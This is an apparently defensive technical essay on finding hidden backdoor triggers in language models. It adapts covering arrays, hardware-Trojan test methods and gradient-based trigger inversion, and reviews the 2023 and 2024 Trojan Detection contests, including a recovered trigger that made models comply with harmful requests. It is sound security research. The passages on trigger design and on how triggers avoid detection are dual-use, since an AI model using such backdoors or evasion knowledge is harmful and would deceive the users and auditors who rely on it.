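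Each event occurs once per test, so these arrays do not cover count triggers. They also do not control how far apart events are. Tong and colleagues found that moving the second part of a trigger one turn later weakened the trigger, and in a ten-event conversation two particular events will often be several turns apart. An auditor should therefore add short conversations in which suspected events follow each other directly. Raunak, Kuhn and Kacker (2025), in *Ensuring Reliability through Combinatorial Sequence Coverage*, discuss measures for ordered combinations of values across several inputs, with versions for adjacent and non-adjacent steps. These measures fit conversations better because each message can have several features.

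### How many factors real faults need

Covering arrays are practical only if most failures depend on a few factors. NIST studied this question in several kinds of software from the late 1990s onward. Kuhn and colleagues report that in a NASA database, 67% of failures needed only one particular value, 93% needed at most two and 98% at most three. *Combinatorial Methods in Software Testing* (Kuhn, 2016) reports that 65% of medical device failures needed one value and 96% needed at most two. Web server faults tended to need more values, with about 40% needing one and almost 90% needing three or fewer.

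No failure in these studies involved more than six factors. One medical device fault occurred only when four conditions were met: the device had given a dose on demand, 31 days had passed, the pump time was unchanged and the battery was charged. Testing each condition separately would not have found it.

Testing only pairs is often not enough. NIST's *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a longer tutorial with the same title as the 2008 article, warns that pairwise testing may miss 10% to 40% of faults or more. Kuhn and colleagues describe tests on 41 versions of an aircraft collision-avoidance module, each with a realistic fault inserted on purpose. Tests covering all pairs found 53% of the faults, and tests covering all sets of up to five found all of them.

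The data concern ordinary programming mistakes. Kuhn suggests that these mistakes seldom need a combination of many values to appear because programmers seldom write conditions with many variables. In 7,685 conditions from aircraft software, the number of variables was similar to the number of factors involved in faults.

A backdoor's author can choose how many features the trigger needs, so this explanation does not apply to backdoors. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) say that if every fault needs n or fewer factors, testing all combinations of n is effectively equivalent to exhaustive testing. An auditor who suspects a planted trigger has no good reason to assume this condition holds for n = 6 or any other number. The same objection applies to using covering arrays to find malicious circuits.

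Researchers chose to use two to five parts in most published experiments with combination triggers, so those numbers are a poor guide to how many parts an attacker would use. The NIST data are more relevant to behaviour that nobody planted, but they come from programs with explicit conditions, whereas a trained model has learned its conditions from examples.

A trigger with more than t features can still appear in the array by chance. Kuhn reports that 33 tests cover every triple of 30 yes-or-no factors. Any six of those factors have 64 patterns, and 33 tests can contain at most 33 of them. If the tests resemble random ones, a six-feature trigger has about a 40% chance of appearing in at least one.

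### An example with 30 prompt features

Suppose an auditor has listed 30 yes-or-no features of prompts, and each appears independently in 2% of natural prompts. Any given three features then occur together in 0.02³, or 8 in a million, of those prompts, so a sample of 10,000 has only about an 8% chance of including a prompt with all three.

Now suppose the auditor writes the prompts and switches each feature on or off at random with equal probability. Any pattern of three features, such as "first and second present, third absent", appears in one prompt in eight. There are 4,060 triples with eight patterns each, so the probability that m prompts miss at least one pattern is at most

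4,060 × 8 × (7/8)^m,

which falls below 1% at m = 113.

| Test set | Prompts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Natural prompts | 10,000 | 8% chance of containing a given triple |
| Natural prompts | 1.6 million | at least 99% chance of containing every triple |
| Features on half the time at random | 113 | at least 99% chance of containing every pattern of every triple |
| Covering array | 33 | certain to contain every pattern of every triple |

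Balancing the features reduces the number of prompts by a factor of about 14,000, and the array reduces it by another factor of 3.4. Most of the benefit comes from making each feature common, which requires no special mathematics. The 33 array tests matter most when each test takes a lot of time or compute, as with a long agent run, or when the auditor needs certainty instead of a high probability.

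Kuhn describes an experiment that supports this comparison, in which testers looked for settings that made a network simulator lock up. A covering array of 752 tests, which contained all sets of four values, found 14 such settings, while the same number of random tests found 10 to 13 on average. With 161 tests, both methods found two or three. The array had little advantage here partly because lock-ups were fairly common, occurring in about 1.6% of random tests.

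Balanced random prompts also partly answer the objection about larger triggers. Each additional feature halves the trigger rate, compared with dividing it by 50 in the natural prompts. A given six-feature trigger appears in one balanced prompt in 64, so 293 prompts have a 99% chance of including it. The auditor needs about 4,700 prompts for the same chance of including a given ten-feature trigger. These figures apply to any trigger of that size built from the 30 listed features, and the auditor does not have to choose t in advance.

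Balancing puts 15 of the 30 features in the average prompt, which may make the prompt look artificial and give the model too much to follow. *TCARD* (2026), a study of how to choose prompt components, limits each prompt to exactly three of 15 candidates because models follow instructions less well when given more of them. A prompt with exactly three features contains only one triple, so testing all 455 triples takes 455 prompts, and a covering array can't reduce that number.

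The auditor can choose a number of features in between, such as six of the 30 per prompt. Each prompt then contains 20 complete triples, and about 2,600 random prompts include all 4,060 with 99% probability. That is many more than 113, but a small fraction of the 1.6 million natural prompts.

### Applying the method to language models

A coverage figure covers only the factors on the auditor's list. If a trigger needs a feature that is not on the list and never occurs in the tests, even a test set with 100% coverage cannot activate it. If the unlisted feature occurs in 2% of the tests by chance, the trigger appears a fiftieth as often as it would if the feature were always present. Auditors can reduce this risk by varying what is not on the list, for instance by taking the rest of each prompt from many sources.

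Cody and colleagues showed that the relationship between coverage and error can depend on a single factor. They trained an image classifier on upright handwritten digits and tested it on rotated ones. Accuracy fell from 99% without rotation to 17% at 90 degrees, while the share of factor combinations in the upright images that were missing from the rotated ones rose to 28%. The researchers used four factors, one of which came from a separate neural network that grouped images by appearance. Without that factor, coverage was no longer related to error, because the other three hardly changed when a digit was rotated.

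The choice of values also matters. Most software inputs can take a huge range of values, and NIST advises testers to reduce each range to a few distinct values. An auditor who tests conversations of 1, 10 and 50 turns would miss a trigger that fires only at turn 23, unless the auditor grades every reply.

Pairs of words are harder to cover than pairs of settings because a prompt can hold only a limited number of words. By the formula for pairs, 17 tests could cover every pair of 10,000 candidate words, but each prompt would have to contain about half of those words. If a prompt can hold only 100 of them, it covers 4,950 of the roughly 50 million pairs, so the auditor needs at least 10,100 prompts, however the words are arranged.

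Testers can't try every possible text, but they can test combinations of a text's properties, such as its length and the number of quotation marks. Kuhn gives the example of a find-and-replace function that failed when the search text and the replacement were both one character long. Seven such properties have only 2,592 combinations, and 19 tests cover all pairs of values. An auditor can use language, topic and file type in the same way. This works for triggers that depend on those properties, but a trigger that depends on one particular word will still appear only by chance.

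Some features cannot occur together. A word processor cannot make the same text both subscript and superscript, and a prompt cannot have both a spreadsheet attached and no attachment. Testers state such constraints in advance, and the test-generation software leaves out the impossible combinations. Qin, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, describe a system with 36 configurations, two of them impossible, for which nine tests cover all valid pairs. An auditor should exclude only impossible combinations. Leaving out a medical question with an unrelated spreadsheet because it seems unlikely would remove the kind of combination that ordinary samples already lack.

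Language models also respond partly at random, so a prompt that contains a trigger may not set it off. Cody and colleagues note that even exhaustive testing of a machine learning system may not reproduce a fault. An auditor should run the array several times. In the example with 30 features, five runs take only 165 prompts. Assigning the features to different columns for each run is better than repeating the same prompts, because the new prompts also contain new combinations of four or more features.

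The auditor also has to recognise the hidden behaviour when it appears. Kuhn and colleagues call this the oracle problem, and note that a thousand inputs are of little help to a tester who cannot tell what the right outputs would be. Software testers can watch for crashes, but a backdoored language model may give a fluent answer that is subtly wrong. A failing prompt with 15 features also does not show which ones mattered. To find out, the auditor can remove one feature at a time and repeat each shortened prompt several times. If the trigger is strict, the behaviour stops whenever a necessary feature is removed.

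### Combinatorial tests of AI models

In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) measured how well several test designs find failures that depend on combinations. They studied four models that answer questions about images, with 2.7 to 8 billion parameters. These were ordinary public models, so the failures were accidental. They altered each image in five ways, such as blurring it, and each question in five ways, such as adding typing errors. Each alteration had four strengths, which gave 400 joint conditions for each of 1,500 questions. The models produced 2.6 million answers.

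Many questions passed every test of a single alteration and failed only when the image and the wording changed together. In one case, Qwen2.5-VL correctly answered "black" when the image was slightly blurred, and again when a few characters in the question were wrong, but answered "brown" with both changes. Of the questions that passed all 40 single tests, 29% failed at least one joint test with Qwen2.5-VL and 26% with Qwen3-VL. Fewer than 0.6% of the joint tests on these questions failed, so an average over all tests would have hidden the problem.

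Because Wan and Wang had run every condition, they could calculate how many of the affected questions an auditor would have found with only 25 joint tests per question:

| Which joint tests come first | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 43% | 44% |
| Covering array for all pairs | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest alterations | 65% | 68% |
| Conditions on which other models failed most | 80% | 80% |

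The random tests drew evenly from the 400 conditions, so they were already balanced. The covering arrays improved on them by a useful but modest 9 to 13 percentage points. The arrays treated the kind and strength of each alteration as four separate factors, so a failure limited to one kind and strength of blur and one kind and strength of typing error depends on a particular combination of four values. An array of 25 tests covers all pairs of values but only 25 of the 400 four-value combinations.

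When Wan and Wang reran the two Qwen models' failed tests, about 90% failed again, while fewer than 1% of a matched set of passed tests failed on the rerun, so the failures were not just random noise.

The success of the last method in the table probably does not extend to backdoors. Different models tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, so one model's failures help predict another's. But an attacker can tie a backdoor to a combination that every other model handles well. Putting the strongest alterations first has a similar weakness, because a trigger need not make the input difficult.

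To avoid testing larger combinations, *TESTIFAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026) tests an image or language classifier with one or two alterations at a time, then predicts its accuracy with three or four. If the alterations act independently, it multiplies their accuracies. For example, if accuracy is 90%, 80% and 70% under three separate alterations, the prediction for all three together is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50%. If the alterations interact, it uses a statistical model trained on the smaller tests. On five classification tasks, the overall estimate was off by less than 7%, and the system needed 60% to 80% fewer model runs.

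Such predictions are useful for gradual losses of accuracy, but they cannot replace tests for a strict trigger. Tests that include only some of the trigger's features show normal behaviour, so a prediction based on them will be of normal behaviour too.

### When higher coverage finds no more failures

Coverage measures only what the tests contained, but in ordinary software it is related to how many faults they find. Qin and colleagues compared 295,624 test sets across 32 testing scenarios and found that the share of value combinations in a test set is a valid predictor of how well it detects faults.

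The number of failures found does not always rise steadily with the size of the combinations tested. Kuhn describes tests of a standard for how browsers handle web pages, in which an exhaustive set of 36,626 tests had found 72 failures. Covering all pairs took 702 tests and found 27 of them. Covering all triples took 1,342 tests and again found 27. Covering all sets of four took 1,818 tests and found all 72. A tester who stopped after the triples might have concluded that the remaining combinations were safe.

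In the image-question experiments, the test set with lower coverage found more failures. The 25 tests that combine every pair of alterations at maximum strength contain only 46 of the 121 possible pairs of values (38%), but they found about 60% of the affected questions for the two Qwen models. The average covering array found fewer, although it contains all 121 pairs.

Neuron coverage, the share of a network's internal units or of their activity patterns that a test set activates, has a similar problem. Wan and Wang cite earlier research showing that raising it did not reliably uncover more defects, and they judge test sets by the number of failures found. Arif and colleagues add that neuron coverage measures do not correspond to meaningful changes in the input. An auditor could therefore activate many more neurons without testing a single new combination of language, topic and file type.

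Cody and colleagues defend input coverage against critics who found that it did not correlate with errors on natural images. In their experiment with digits rotated by 45 degrees, the classifier was right on 49% of images whose pairs of values had all occurred in training, but on only 18% of images with at least one new pair. This supports using coverage to find unfamiliar inputs, although the result comes from one simple task and depends on the researchers' choice of factors.

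Coverage is useful for finding hidden triggers whether or not it correlates with ordinary errors. A backdoor triggered by a mildly blurred image would never activate in the 25 maximum-strength tests, however many other failures they found, but every one of the covering arrays would include a mildly blurred image.

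## What hidden triggers in circuits show about test design

Chip testers face much the same problem as people who audit language models, but they can measure how well their tests work. A hardware Trojan is a malicious change to a circuit that has no effect until its trigger occurs. Researchers can insert thousands of Trojans into a simulated circuit, run a set of tests and count how many Trojans the tests activate. Experiments with language models usually cover only a few triggers, because each new backdoor requires training another model.

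The triggers in circuits also resemble those that behavioural audits miss. *MERO*, a 2009 paper by Chakraborty, Wolff and colleagues, describes Trojans with combination triggers, which activate when several internal signals take particular values at once. Other Trojans activate after a condition has occurred a certain number of times, or after several conditions have occurred in a fixed order. *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2026) lists rare values, delays and rare input sequences as typical triggers.

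Chip testing is easier than behavioural auditing in one respect, because testers can usually compare a circuit's outputs with those of a trusted version, and a single wrong bit reveals a Trojan. The benchmarks make the task look easier than it is, since a real tester does not know whether a circuit is infected (Sarihi, Patooghy and colleagues, 2024, *Hiding in Plain Sight*).

### Why random tests worked on an encryption module

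Voyiatzis, Stefanidis and Kitsos (2016), in *Efficient Triggering of Trojan Hardware Logic*, tested a module that encrypts data with AES, a standard cipher. Each Trojan watched between two and eight bits of a 128-bit input. When those bits matched a certain pattern, the module switched between encrypting and decrypting, which made its output wrong. The researchers used covering arrays, which contain every pattern of a given number of bits, and compared them with equally large sets of random tests:

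| Bits in the trigger | Possible patterns | Tests in the array | Patterns covered by as many random tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32,512 | 11 | 94.92% |
| 3 | 2.7 million | 37 | 99.20% |
| 4 | 171 million | 112 | 99.92% |
| 5 | 8.5 billion | 252 | 99.96% |
| 6 | 347 billion | 720 | 99.998% |
| 8 | 366 trillion | 17,544 | not counted |

The random tests activated the Trojans about as often as the arrays did. Of the ten Trojans in the comparison, six activated more often under random tests, three more often under the arrays, and one equally often under both.

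Random tests did so well because each input bit was 1 in about half of them. Any eight-bit pattern then appears in one test in 256, so 17,544 random tests should contain it about 69 times. The four eight-bit Trojans in the comparison activated 62 to 82 times. The small gaps in coverage are also what we would expect by chance. The probability that 720 random tests all miss a given six-bit pattern is (63/64)^720, or about 0.001%.

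A tester needs only 1,177 random tests for a 99% chance of activating one particular eight-bit trigger. The array is about 15 times as large, but it is certain to activate all 366 trillion possible triggers. That certainty is most useful when testers reuse the same test set, because every audit that uses a fixed random set will miss the same patterns.

The arrays covered some patterns more often than others. At one set of eight positions, the largest array activated the trigger 272 times when the pattern was all ones and 43 times when it was one of the mixed patterns.

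In *Hardware Trojan detection using exhaustive testing of k-bit subspaces*, Lesperance, Kulkarni and Cheng (2015) note that all data bits entering an encryption circuit are equally easy to control, so a tester has no reason to concentrate on some of them. Features of natural prompts are much less balanced, so the AES result supports testing with random prompts in which the auditor has balanced the features, but not with random samples of ordinary traffic.

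### Making rare internal conditions occur repeatedly

A signal inside a circuit can be heavily skewed towards one value even when each input bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If an internal signal is 1 only when ten particular input bits are all 1, random tests produce that value on average once in 1,024 attempts. Such rare values are well suited to triggers because ordinary testing seldom produces them.

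MERO, short for Multiple Excitation of Rare Occurrence, concentrates the tests on these values. It works in four steps:

1. Simulate a clean version of the circuit with 100,000 random tests and list every internal signal value that occurs in fewer than 20% of them. These are the rare conditions.
2. Sort the random tests by how many rare conditions each one satisfies.
3. Starting with the best test, flip one input bit at a time. Keep a flip if the test then satisfies more of the rare conditions that have not yet occurred N times.
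4. Add the altered test to the final set if it helps at least one such condition, and stop once every condition has occurred N times.

The idea comes from manufacturing testing, where N-detect test sets check for each possible defect with at least N different tests. Repetition helps because each new test produces the same rare condition alongside different values elsewhere in the circuit, and one of those combinations may be the trigger.

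Chakraborty and colleagues give a formula for how much repetition helps. Suppose a trigger needs q independent conditions with probabilities p₁, …, p_q. Making the first condition occur N times takes T = c × N/p₁ tests, where c is a constant of at least 1 that depends on the test set. All q conditions occur together in a share p₁ × p₂ × … × p_q of the tests, so the expected number of joint activations is

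S = c × N × p₂ × p₃ × … × p_q.

With c = 1, N = 1,000 and a probability of 0.1 for each condition, a two-condition trigger is expected to activate 100 times, a four-condition trigger once and an eight-condition trigger 0.0001 times. S grows in proportion to N, but each extra condition divides it by ten. The formula probably underestimates what MERO achieves, because it assumes the conditions are independent, while MERO's alterations make more rare conditions occur together in each test.

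The researchers compared three kinds of test set on eight circuits, using 10,000 or 100,000 randomly chosen Trojans per circuit. These are the average results for triggers with four conditions:

| Test set | Triggers activated | Trojans detected |
|---|---|---|
| Standard manufacturing tests | 19.69% | 13.37% |
| 100,000 random tests | 88.73% | 72.30% |
| MERO | 93.50% | 82.78% |

MERO needed 14,534 tests on average, about 85% fewer than the random set. The researchers reported this saving for triggers with two conditions, but the algorithm does not use the number of conditions in a trigger to build its test set.

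Manufacturing tests check for individual signals stuck at 0 or 1, so they produce any particular combination of signals only by chance. They activated 75% of triggers with two conditions but only 20% of those with four.

The average improvement over random testing came mostly from one circuit, s15850, where coverage rose from 48% to 80%. On two of the other circuits, random testing activated more triggers than MERO did, but it used about 7 times as many tests on one and about 20 times as many on the other.

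A test can activate a Trojan without detecting it, because the wrong value also has to reach an output. On the circuit c2670, random tests activated 93% of the four-condition triggers but detected only 30% of the Trojans, while MERO detected 90%. On another small circuit, detection improved by 6.5% when the researchers also favoured tests that made more internal signals visible at the outputs. Auditors of language models could similarly favour prompts where a wrong answer would be obvious.

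### Triggers that count

The same paper tests Trojans with counters that advance whenever two rare conditions occur together. On s15850, random tests activated 94.20% of the Trojans without a counter but only 48.59% of those whose counter had 32 states. MERO's coverage fell much less, from 95.91% to 79.80%, because its tests repeatedly produce the rare conditions that advance the counter. On the other two circuits, both methods activated at least 97% of the 32-state Trojans, so MERO's advantage again comes from a single circuit.

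Chakraborty and colleagues expect similar results for Trojans triggered by different conditions in a fixed order, provided each condition is equally rare and the Trojan never returns to an earlier state. They did not simulate such Trojans, and they note that coverage could change if the Trojan can return.

These results apply to language models only if the repetitions happen within one conversation. A chip's counter can keep its value from one test to the next, so occurrences spread over thousands of tests add up. A chatbot without memory can't carry a count from one conversation to the next. If an auditor makes a rare feature occur once in each of 1,000 conversations, they still haven't tested what happens when it occurs twice in the same conversation.

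### Putting many rare conditions into one test

MERO does much worse when triggers have more conditions or the conditions are rarer. Lyu and Mishra (2021), in *Scalable Activation of Rare Triggers in Hardware Trojans*, counted how often its tests satisfied each rare condition. The target was 1,000 times each, but the tests satisfied the easier conditions far more often than that and the rarest almost never. The likely reason, according to *AdaTest* (2022), is that flipping bits in random tests explores only a small part of the possible inputs.

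Even when MERO met the target on the circuit c5315, with every rare condition occurring at least 1,000 times, it activated only 50.6% of triggers with eight conditions. N-detect counts each condition separately, and the conditions in a trigger may seldom occur together.

Lyu and Mishra's method, TARMAC, tries to satisfy as many rare conditions as possible in each test. It starts with one randomly chosen condition and adds others one at a time. After each addition, a solver checks whether any input can satisfy the whole group. The check has to cover the whole group because three conditions can be compatible in every pair and still be impossible together. When no further condition fits, the solver produces an input that satisfies the whole group, and that input becomes a test.

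A test that satisfies 200 conditions activates every trigger made from those conditions, including about 55 trillion possible eight-condition triggers. Lyu and Mishra prove that the smallest set of tests that activates every possible trigger has one test for each group of compatible conditions to which no other condition can be added. Large circuits can have far too many such groups to list, so in practice TARMAC samples them at random and cannot guarantee that its tests activate every trigger.

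The researchers tried 1,000 eight-condition triggers in each of nine circuits. TARMAC used the same number of tests as MERO:

| Test set | Average coverage | Coverage on a MIPS processor |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 13.4% | 0% |
| MERO | 30.7% | 0.2% |
| TARMAC | 93.1% | 95.6% |

Every method activated all the triggers in one of the nine circuits. Without that circuit, the average falls to 2.5% for random tests and 22.0% for MERO, but TARMAC still reaches 92.2%.

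### Later methods and their limits

Gohil, Patnaik and colleagues (2022) later tried to match TARMAC's coverage with fewer tests. In *DETERRENT*, they trained a program by trial and error to find large groups of compatible conditions. For four-condition triggers in four circuits, it covered an average of 95.75%, compared with 83.5% for TARMAC. The paper reports 169 times fewer tests on average across seven circuits, but two of them account for nearly all of the reduction. On the other five, the reduction was between 1.01 and 5.08 times. The coverage figures are also fairly imprecise, because the researchers inserted only 100 Trojans per circuit.

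Jayasena and Mishra, in *Scalable Detection of Hardware Trojans using ATPG-based Activation of Rare Events*, used industrial test-generation software instead of TARMAC's solver. On seven standard circuits with triggers of one to six conditions, their version of the grouping method detected 100% of the Trojans, compared with 72.8% for TARMAC and 29.8% for MERO. Their version of N-detect, which forces each condition to occur close to N times, detected 94.2%. Repeating each condition can therefore work well if the tests produce even the rarest ones.

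Jayasena and Mishra report surprisingly low coverage for MERO, 28% on c2670. The original MERO paper reports that, on the same circuit and with the same N and rarity threshold, it detected 90% of Trojans with four-condition triggers and 96% of those with two. The two teams sampled Trojans differently and used different software, and neither paper explains the gap. Coverage figures are therefore safest to compare within a single experiment, and the same is likely true of activation rates for language models.

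Larger circuits were much harder to test. TARMAC had worked well on the MIPS processor, but when Jayasena and Mishra ran it on a complete AES design and two much larger processors, it could not process any of them. Their own grouping method covered 91% of triggers in the AES design, but only 59% and 55% in the two processors, after more than five days of computing for each. These tests considered only the 130 rarest signals in each design.

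All these methods also depend on the list of rare conditions. If the threshold for rarity is too low, the list omits conditions that a trigger may use, and if it is too high, generating the tests takes much longer. Tests can still activate a trigger when the list omits a few of its more common conditions. In Lyu and Mishra's experiments, TARMAC activated a Trojan that depended on 14 signals, even though five were not on the list, because common values often occur by chance.

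Direct control over a circuit's internal state can matter more than the choice of method. Some chips have scan chains, which let a tester load values into the internal registers instead of reaching them through a series of inputs. Jayasena and Mishra tested ten AES designs whose triggers were in rarely executed branches of the code. Their N-detect method reached 20% to 100% of the rare branches without scan chains, often after many hours, and 100% in every design within 11 seconds with scan chains. Auditors of language models get a similar advantage from supplying a ready-made conversation history.

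### Choosing rare conditions for a language model

The simplest stand-ins for rare internal conditions are prompt features that an auditor can set directly, such as an unusual language or file type. The auditor can count how often each feature occurs and add more prompts with the rare ones. But if every prompt contains exactly one rare feature, no two will ever occur together, even if each occurs 1,000 times.

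Putting several features into each test helps, as it does with TARMAC. Suppose an auditor has 100 rare features and writes 1,000 prompts, each with ten of them chosen at random. Each feature then occurs about 100 times, and any given three have about a 52% chance of appearing together at least once. Doubling the number of prompts raises that chance to about 77%, while doubling the number of features per prompt raises it to 99.9%. The number of features a prompt can hold limits this approach, as it does with covering arrays.

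Features of the prompt may not correspond to the conditions that matter inside the model, so an alternative is to measure neuron coverage, which is how much of a network's internal activity a test set has produced. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, tested seven such measures on five language models. Inputs that caused errors increased coverage by only 0.32% more than inputs with random noise did, so most of the increase came from the inputs being new. The errors came from adversarial examples, not backdoors, but the result gives auditors little reason to expect that higher neuron coverage will uncover a trigger.

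Sparse autoencoders may provide a better list. They break a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which correspond to a recognisable topic or pattern. *Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering* (2025) reports that around 10,000 prompts activated more than 99% of the features in the first layer of some models. Coverage was lower in deeper layers, where some features are rare and others may never activate.

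Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Less is Enough*, have already automated something close to MERO's first steps to improve training data. They listed the task-relevant features that a dataset never activated, had a language model write examples from descriptions of those features, and kept the examples that activated them strongly. Training on 2,000 of these examples worked about as well as training on 300,000 from an earlier method.

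An auditor could use the same procedure to write test prompts, making each rare feature occur many times and combining several features in each prompt. None of these studies tested this on models with known triggers, so whether it would find backdoors is conjecture. Two differences from circuits could make it less effective. Training a backdoor into a model may create an internal feature that the autoencoder does not represent. Language models also have no equivalent of TARMAC's solver, which can prove that a group of conditions cannot be met together, so an auditor who fails to activate several features together cannot tell whether any prompt could.

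The procedure also requires access to the model's internals, just as *Multi-criteria Hardware Trojan Detection* (2023) notes that TARMAC requires access to a circuit's. In *COVERT* (2026), Hasan, Paria and colleagues partly avoided this restriction for processors. They identified rare internal events in an openly published processor design, had a language model write programs that caused them, and ran those programs on two other processors whose internal designs they had not used to write the tests. The programs caused 79% to 100% of the rare events on a processor with the same instruction set, depending on the part of the chip, and 85% on a more distantly related one. For triggers that combined several events, coverage on the first of these two ranged from about 60% to nearly 100%.

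These figures may be optimistic because the researchers left out signals that never changed while the published design ran ordinary programs, and those signals could include the rarest ones.

Testers could approach a closed language model similarly, by finding rare features in an open model, writing prompts that activate them, and sending those prompts to the closed one. *Less is Enough* offers some support for this, since it found features that models from the LLaMA, Mistral and Qwen families share. Nobody seems to have tried the approach on backdoors. It could work only for triggers made of features that both models have, so it would miss a trigger that depends on a new feature created by the attacker's training.

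## Searching for an unknown trigger by optimisation

An auditor who has no list of features to combine can choose a bad output and search for an input that produces it. In this method, called trigger inversion, a program keeps changing an input until the model produces the bad output. The model's probabilities guide the search, so it can find strings that no tester would have thought of. But it works well only if parts of the trigger make the bad output more likely even without the rest. In public contests, it has mostly found inputs that produce the bad output but are not the trigger.

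### How the search works

Trigger inversion has four steps:

1. Choose a suspected bad output a, such as a command that deletes files.
2. Attach a candidate trigger z, which can start as random tokens, to a few ordinary prompts x₁, …, x_n.
3. Score the candidate by how likely it makes the bad output.
4. Replace a token in z, keep the change if the score rises, and repeat.

A common score is the average log-probability of the bad output:

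S(z) = (1/n) × Σ log p(a | x_i, z).

Averaging over several prompts favours strings that work everywhere, as a trigger usually does, over strings that happen to suit one prompt.

Scoring every possible replacement takes a long time, so most methods first estimate which ones will help. A model represents each token as a list of numbers, or vector. If e is the vector of the current token and e′ that of its replacement, the score changes by approximately (e′ − e) · ∇S, where ∇S is the gradient, the direction in which the score rises fastest. One gradient calculation is enough to rank the whole vocabulary at a given position, but it requires access to the model's weights. The estimate is rough, so the program then computes the exact scores of the most promising replacements. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes several such methods. The most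 successful, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), compares replacements at all positions together and makes the single best one it finds.

Scores reveal changes too small to notice in the model's replies. Suppose a token raises the probability of the bad output from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000. An auditor who only reads replies needs about 3,000 of them for a 95% chance of seeing the output at least once, whereas the score shows the hundredfold rise immediately.

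### How the cost grows with the length of the trigger

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000 possible one-token triggers, 2.5 billion pairs and 125 trillion triples. The table shows how long it takes to try them all at 1,000 candidates per second, compared with a search that can find one token at a time:

| Tokens in the trigger | Candidates in a blind search | Time | Candidates if each token raises the score | Time |
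|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | 50 seconds | 50,000 | 50 seconds |
| 2 | 2.5 billion | 29 days | 100,000 | under 2 minutes |
| 3 | 125 trillion | 4,000 years | 150,000 | 2.5 minutes |
| 5 | 3 × 10²³ | 10 trillion years | 250,000 | about 4 minutes |

Searching one token at a time is fast because the program can keep each token that raises the score while it looks for the next. If a trigger needs two tokens and neither raises the score alone, the gradient gives no useful direction, and the program can find the exact pair only by luck.

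An optimisation search may be able to find even a strict trigger. Huang and colleagues tested their two-word backdoors by counting replies, a method that can miss a slight rise in the probability of the planted answer. One of the words alone may have caused such a rise, which would be enough to guide a search.

A blind search also has more candidates to try when the parts of a combination trigger can be in different places. If two tokens have to be in two different messages of a ten-message conversation, there are 45 possible pairs of messages, and the 2.5 billion token pairs become about 112 billion candidates.

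### The 2023 contest: the right output from the wrong input

The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge was a public contest to find triggers planted in two Pythia language models, with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters. (Trojan is another word for backdoor.) Each model had 1,000 triggers, ten for each of 100 harmful outputs. A trigger was a piece of text that made the model produce the corresponding output. Contestants received all 100 outputs and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80.

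The contest scored entries from 0 to 1 on how well the submitted strings produced the planted outputs and on recall, which measured how closely the strings resembled the true triggers. With its standard settings, GCG scored 0.068 for producing the outputs and 0.109 for recall. The winning team's improved version scored 0.987 and 0.167. Maloyan and colleagues note that random sentences similar to the known triggers would have had a recall of 0.14 to 0.17, because they share some words with the true triggers by chance. The winning team therefore found strings that produced almost all the planted outputs but revealed almost nothing about the true triggers.

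*Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, 2024) gives part of the reason why optimisation misses true triggers. When the team that won the contest for the smaller model started GCG from a true trigger in that model, the search stayed there only about 33% of the time. Otherwise, it found a nearby string that made the planted output even more likely. A search that reached the true trigger would therefore usually have moved on. In the models from the contest's practice phase, the search stayed at only 5.5% of the true triggers.

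A string found by optimisation can show that the model can produce the bad output, but it doesn't prove that someone planted a backdoor, because the same kind of search can force unwanted outputs from models that nobody has tampered with. The auditor should therefore run the search on a comparable clean model too. The string is also little help in estimating how often users will meet the real trigger, since they are unlikely to type random-looking tokens by accident.

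The contestants had more help than an auditor normally would. They had the original model, the full list of bad outputs and some of the triggers. Straznickas and colleagues expect recovering a trigger to be much harder without this help, although they think simply detecting a tampered model is probably easier. They also found that a known trigger was a good starting point when searching for a trigger for a different output, and the search sometimes took only one to three steps. An auditor who has found one trigger should therefore start later searches from it.

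### The 2024 contest: finding triggers by comparing models

A 2024 contest used five versions of Llama-2-7B that had been trained to refuse harmful requests. The training method was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model learns from people's judgements of its answers. Each version had a secret string that made it comply with any request the string was added to. Contestants had to find the string of 5 to 15 tokens that produced the most harmful replies. There was no fixed bad output to aim for, so a separate model scored how harmful the replies were.

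The competition described in *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) received 12 valid entries. The best entry produced 91% of the total change in harmfulness score that the planted triggers produced, the second 84% and the third 65%. Krystof Mitka, who came second, found the trigger "ILoveAppleJuice" exactly and another except for its final exclamation mark. In the model with the "ILoveAppleJuice" trigger, the winning team found a string that had a stronger effect than the planted one but shared no tokens with it.

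The top two teams did better at recovering triggers than anyone in 2023 mainly because they could compare the five models. All five came from the same original model, so the vectors of a trigger's tokens had changed unusually much in the model that contained it. For four of the models, the winning team used this comparison to narrow about 32,000 candidate tokens to between 33 and 62. Sixty-two tokens can form 916 million five-token strings, compared with more than 10²² for the full vocabulary. The organisers had also announced that the triggers contained no spaces and that some were readable English, which helped Mitka guess missing words.

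Rando and colleagues point out that an auditor is unlikely to have several such models to compare. They also deliberately made the backdoors strong, so weaker ones might be harder to find.

The average effect of random strings on the harmfulness score ranged from about 2% of the planted trigger's effect in one model to 30% in another. An auditor should therefore measure the effect of random strings of the same length before treating a change in behaviour as evidence of a partial trigger.

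### What has followed

*MLRC-Bench* (2025), which tests how well AI agents can do machine-learning research, adapts a similar contest as one of its tasks. The agent has to recover triggers of up to ten tokens from models that write code. The scoring again separates recall from success in producing the bad output, and the agent again knows the bad outputs in advance.

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) puts the best recall in the 2023 contest only 0.027 above random guessing, and questions whether existing inversion methods are reliable enough for audits. It suggests that the gap between producing the output and finding the trigger grows with model size, but nobody has tested this on larger models.

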